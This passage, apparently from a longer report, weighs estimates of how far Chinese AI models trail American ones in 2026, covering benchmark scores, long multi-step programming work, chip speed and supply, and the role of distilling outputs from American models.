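This helps reconcile two figures that seem to conflict. Qiu Bing wrote that the top American and Chinese models were only about 2.7 percentage points apart on combined evaluations as of March 2026. In June, Xie Zefeng reported in *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (2026) that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Xie considered the strongest Chinese model, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

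The significance of a 2.7-point difference depends on the scores. A model that scores 47.3 makes about 5% more mistakes than one that scores 50, but a model that scores 92.3 makes 54% more than one that scores 95. Eight months is also a long time in such a fast-moving field. Xie attributed the estimate only to "research", without naming the study, so it should be treated with some caution. It is the latest dated estimate of the gap in months that the searches found, and it fits the general picture in December 2026, when the best Chinese models were still some months behind. In 2025 the investor Kai-Fu Lee had told People's Daily that the gap was down to a few months, in an interview that his own AI company, 01.AI, republished. Lee had an interest in saying so, and the two estimates were probably based on different measures, so they don't show that China fell further behind between them.

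Wang Lingyi, in *别再问追没追上* (2026), thought it was a mistake to reduce the gap to one number. Wang gave more weight to downloads and users' experience than to test scores, and found that Chinese models had more or less caught up in ordinary Chinese conversation and in small models that run on a personal computer. They were close in reading documents and making short videos. They were clearly behind in programming jobs that run for hours across many files and tools, and Wang expected them to need another one to two years to catch up there.

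Errors add up over a long job, as they do over a long answer. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time does almost as well on a single question as one that gets it right 99% of the time. But if errors are independent, the first model has a 13% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake, and the second has a 37% chance.

Chips were still the most common explanation. Xie wrote that Chinese chips were mostly used to run finished models and played only a minor part in training. Xie also contrasted DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameters with the 10 trillion attributed to Anthropic's Mythos, but parameters are no better a measure of quality here than they were in the count of 79. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimated that Nvidia's B200 was about three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. The difference between the two sides' chips had been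 roughly tenfold in 2018. Chip supply may now be a tighter limit than chip speed. Cui Shuang reported in *算力资源紧张,国产AI如何补上“关键一环”* (2026) that the Chinese developer Zhipu restricted sales of its coding subscription in January 2026 because it was short of computing power. Cui also cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that China made about 34% of its own AI processors in 2024 and could reach 82% in 2027.

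Distillation may help explain how Chinese developers got so close. A developer using this method sends a stronger model many requests, keeps the good answers, and fine-tunes its own model to predict them token by token. This saves much of the cost of hiring people to write examples, and the answers can also show how to work through a hard problem step by step.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. Xie wrote that distillation by DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had set off a new round of contention between China and the United States.

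It is hard to tell how much of the narrowing distillation explains, because outsiders can't retrain the same Chinese model without the American outputs and see how much worse it gets. There is also some evidence that distillation has limits. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained to imitate ChatGPT could look similar on some tests while knowing less and reasoning less well. A developer still needs a strong pretrained model of its own to benefit much from another model's outputs, and it can only distill a model that somebody else has already built. Xie saw distillation mainly as a way for companies like DeepSeek to cut costs when they could not get enough chips. If so, the export controls may have encouraged a practice that the two countries now argue about.
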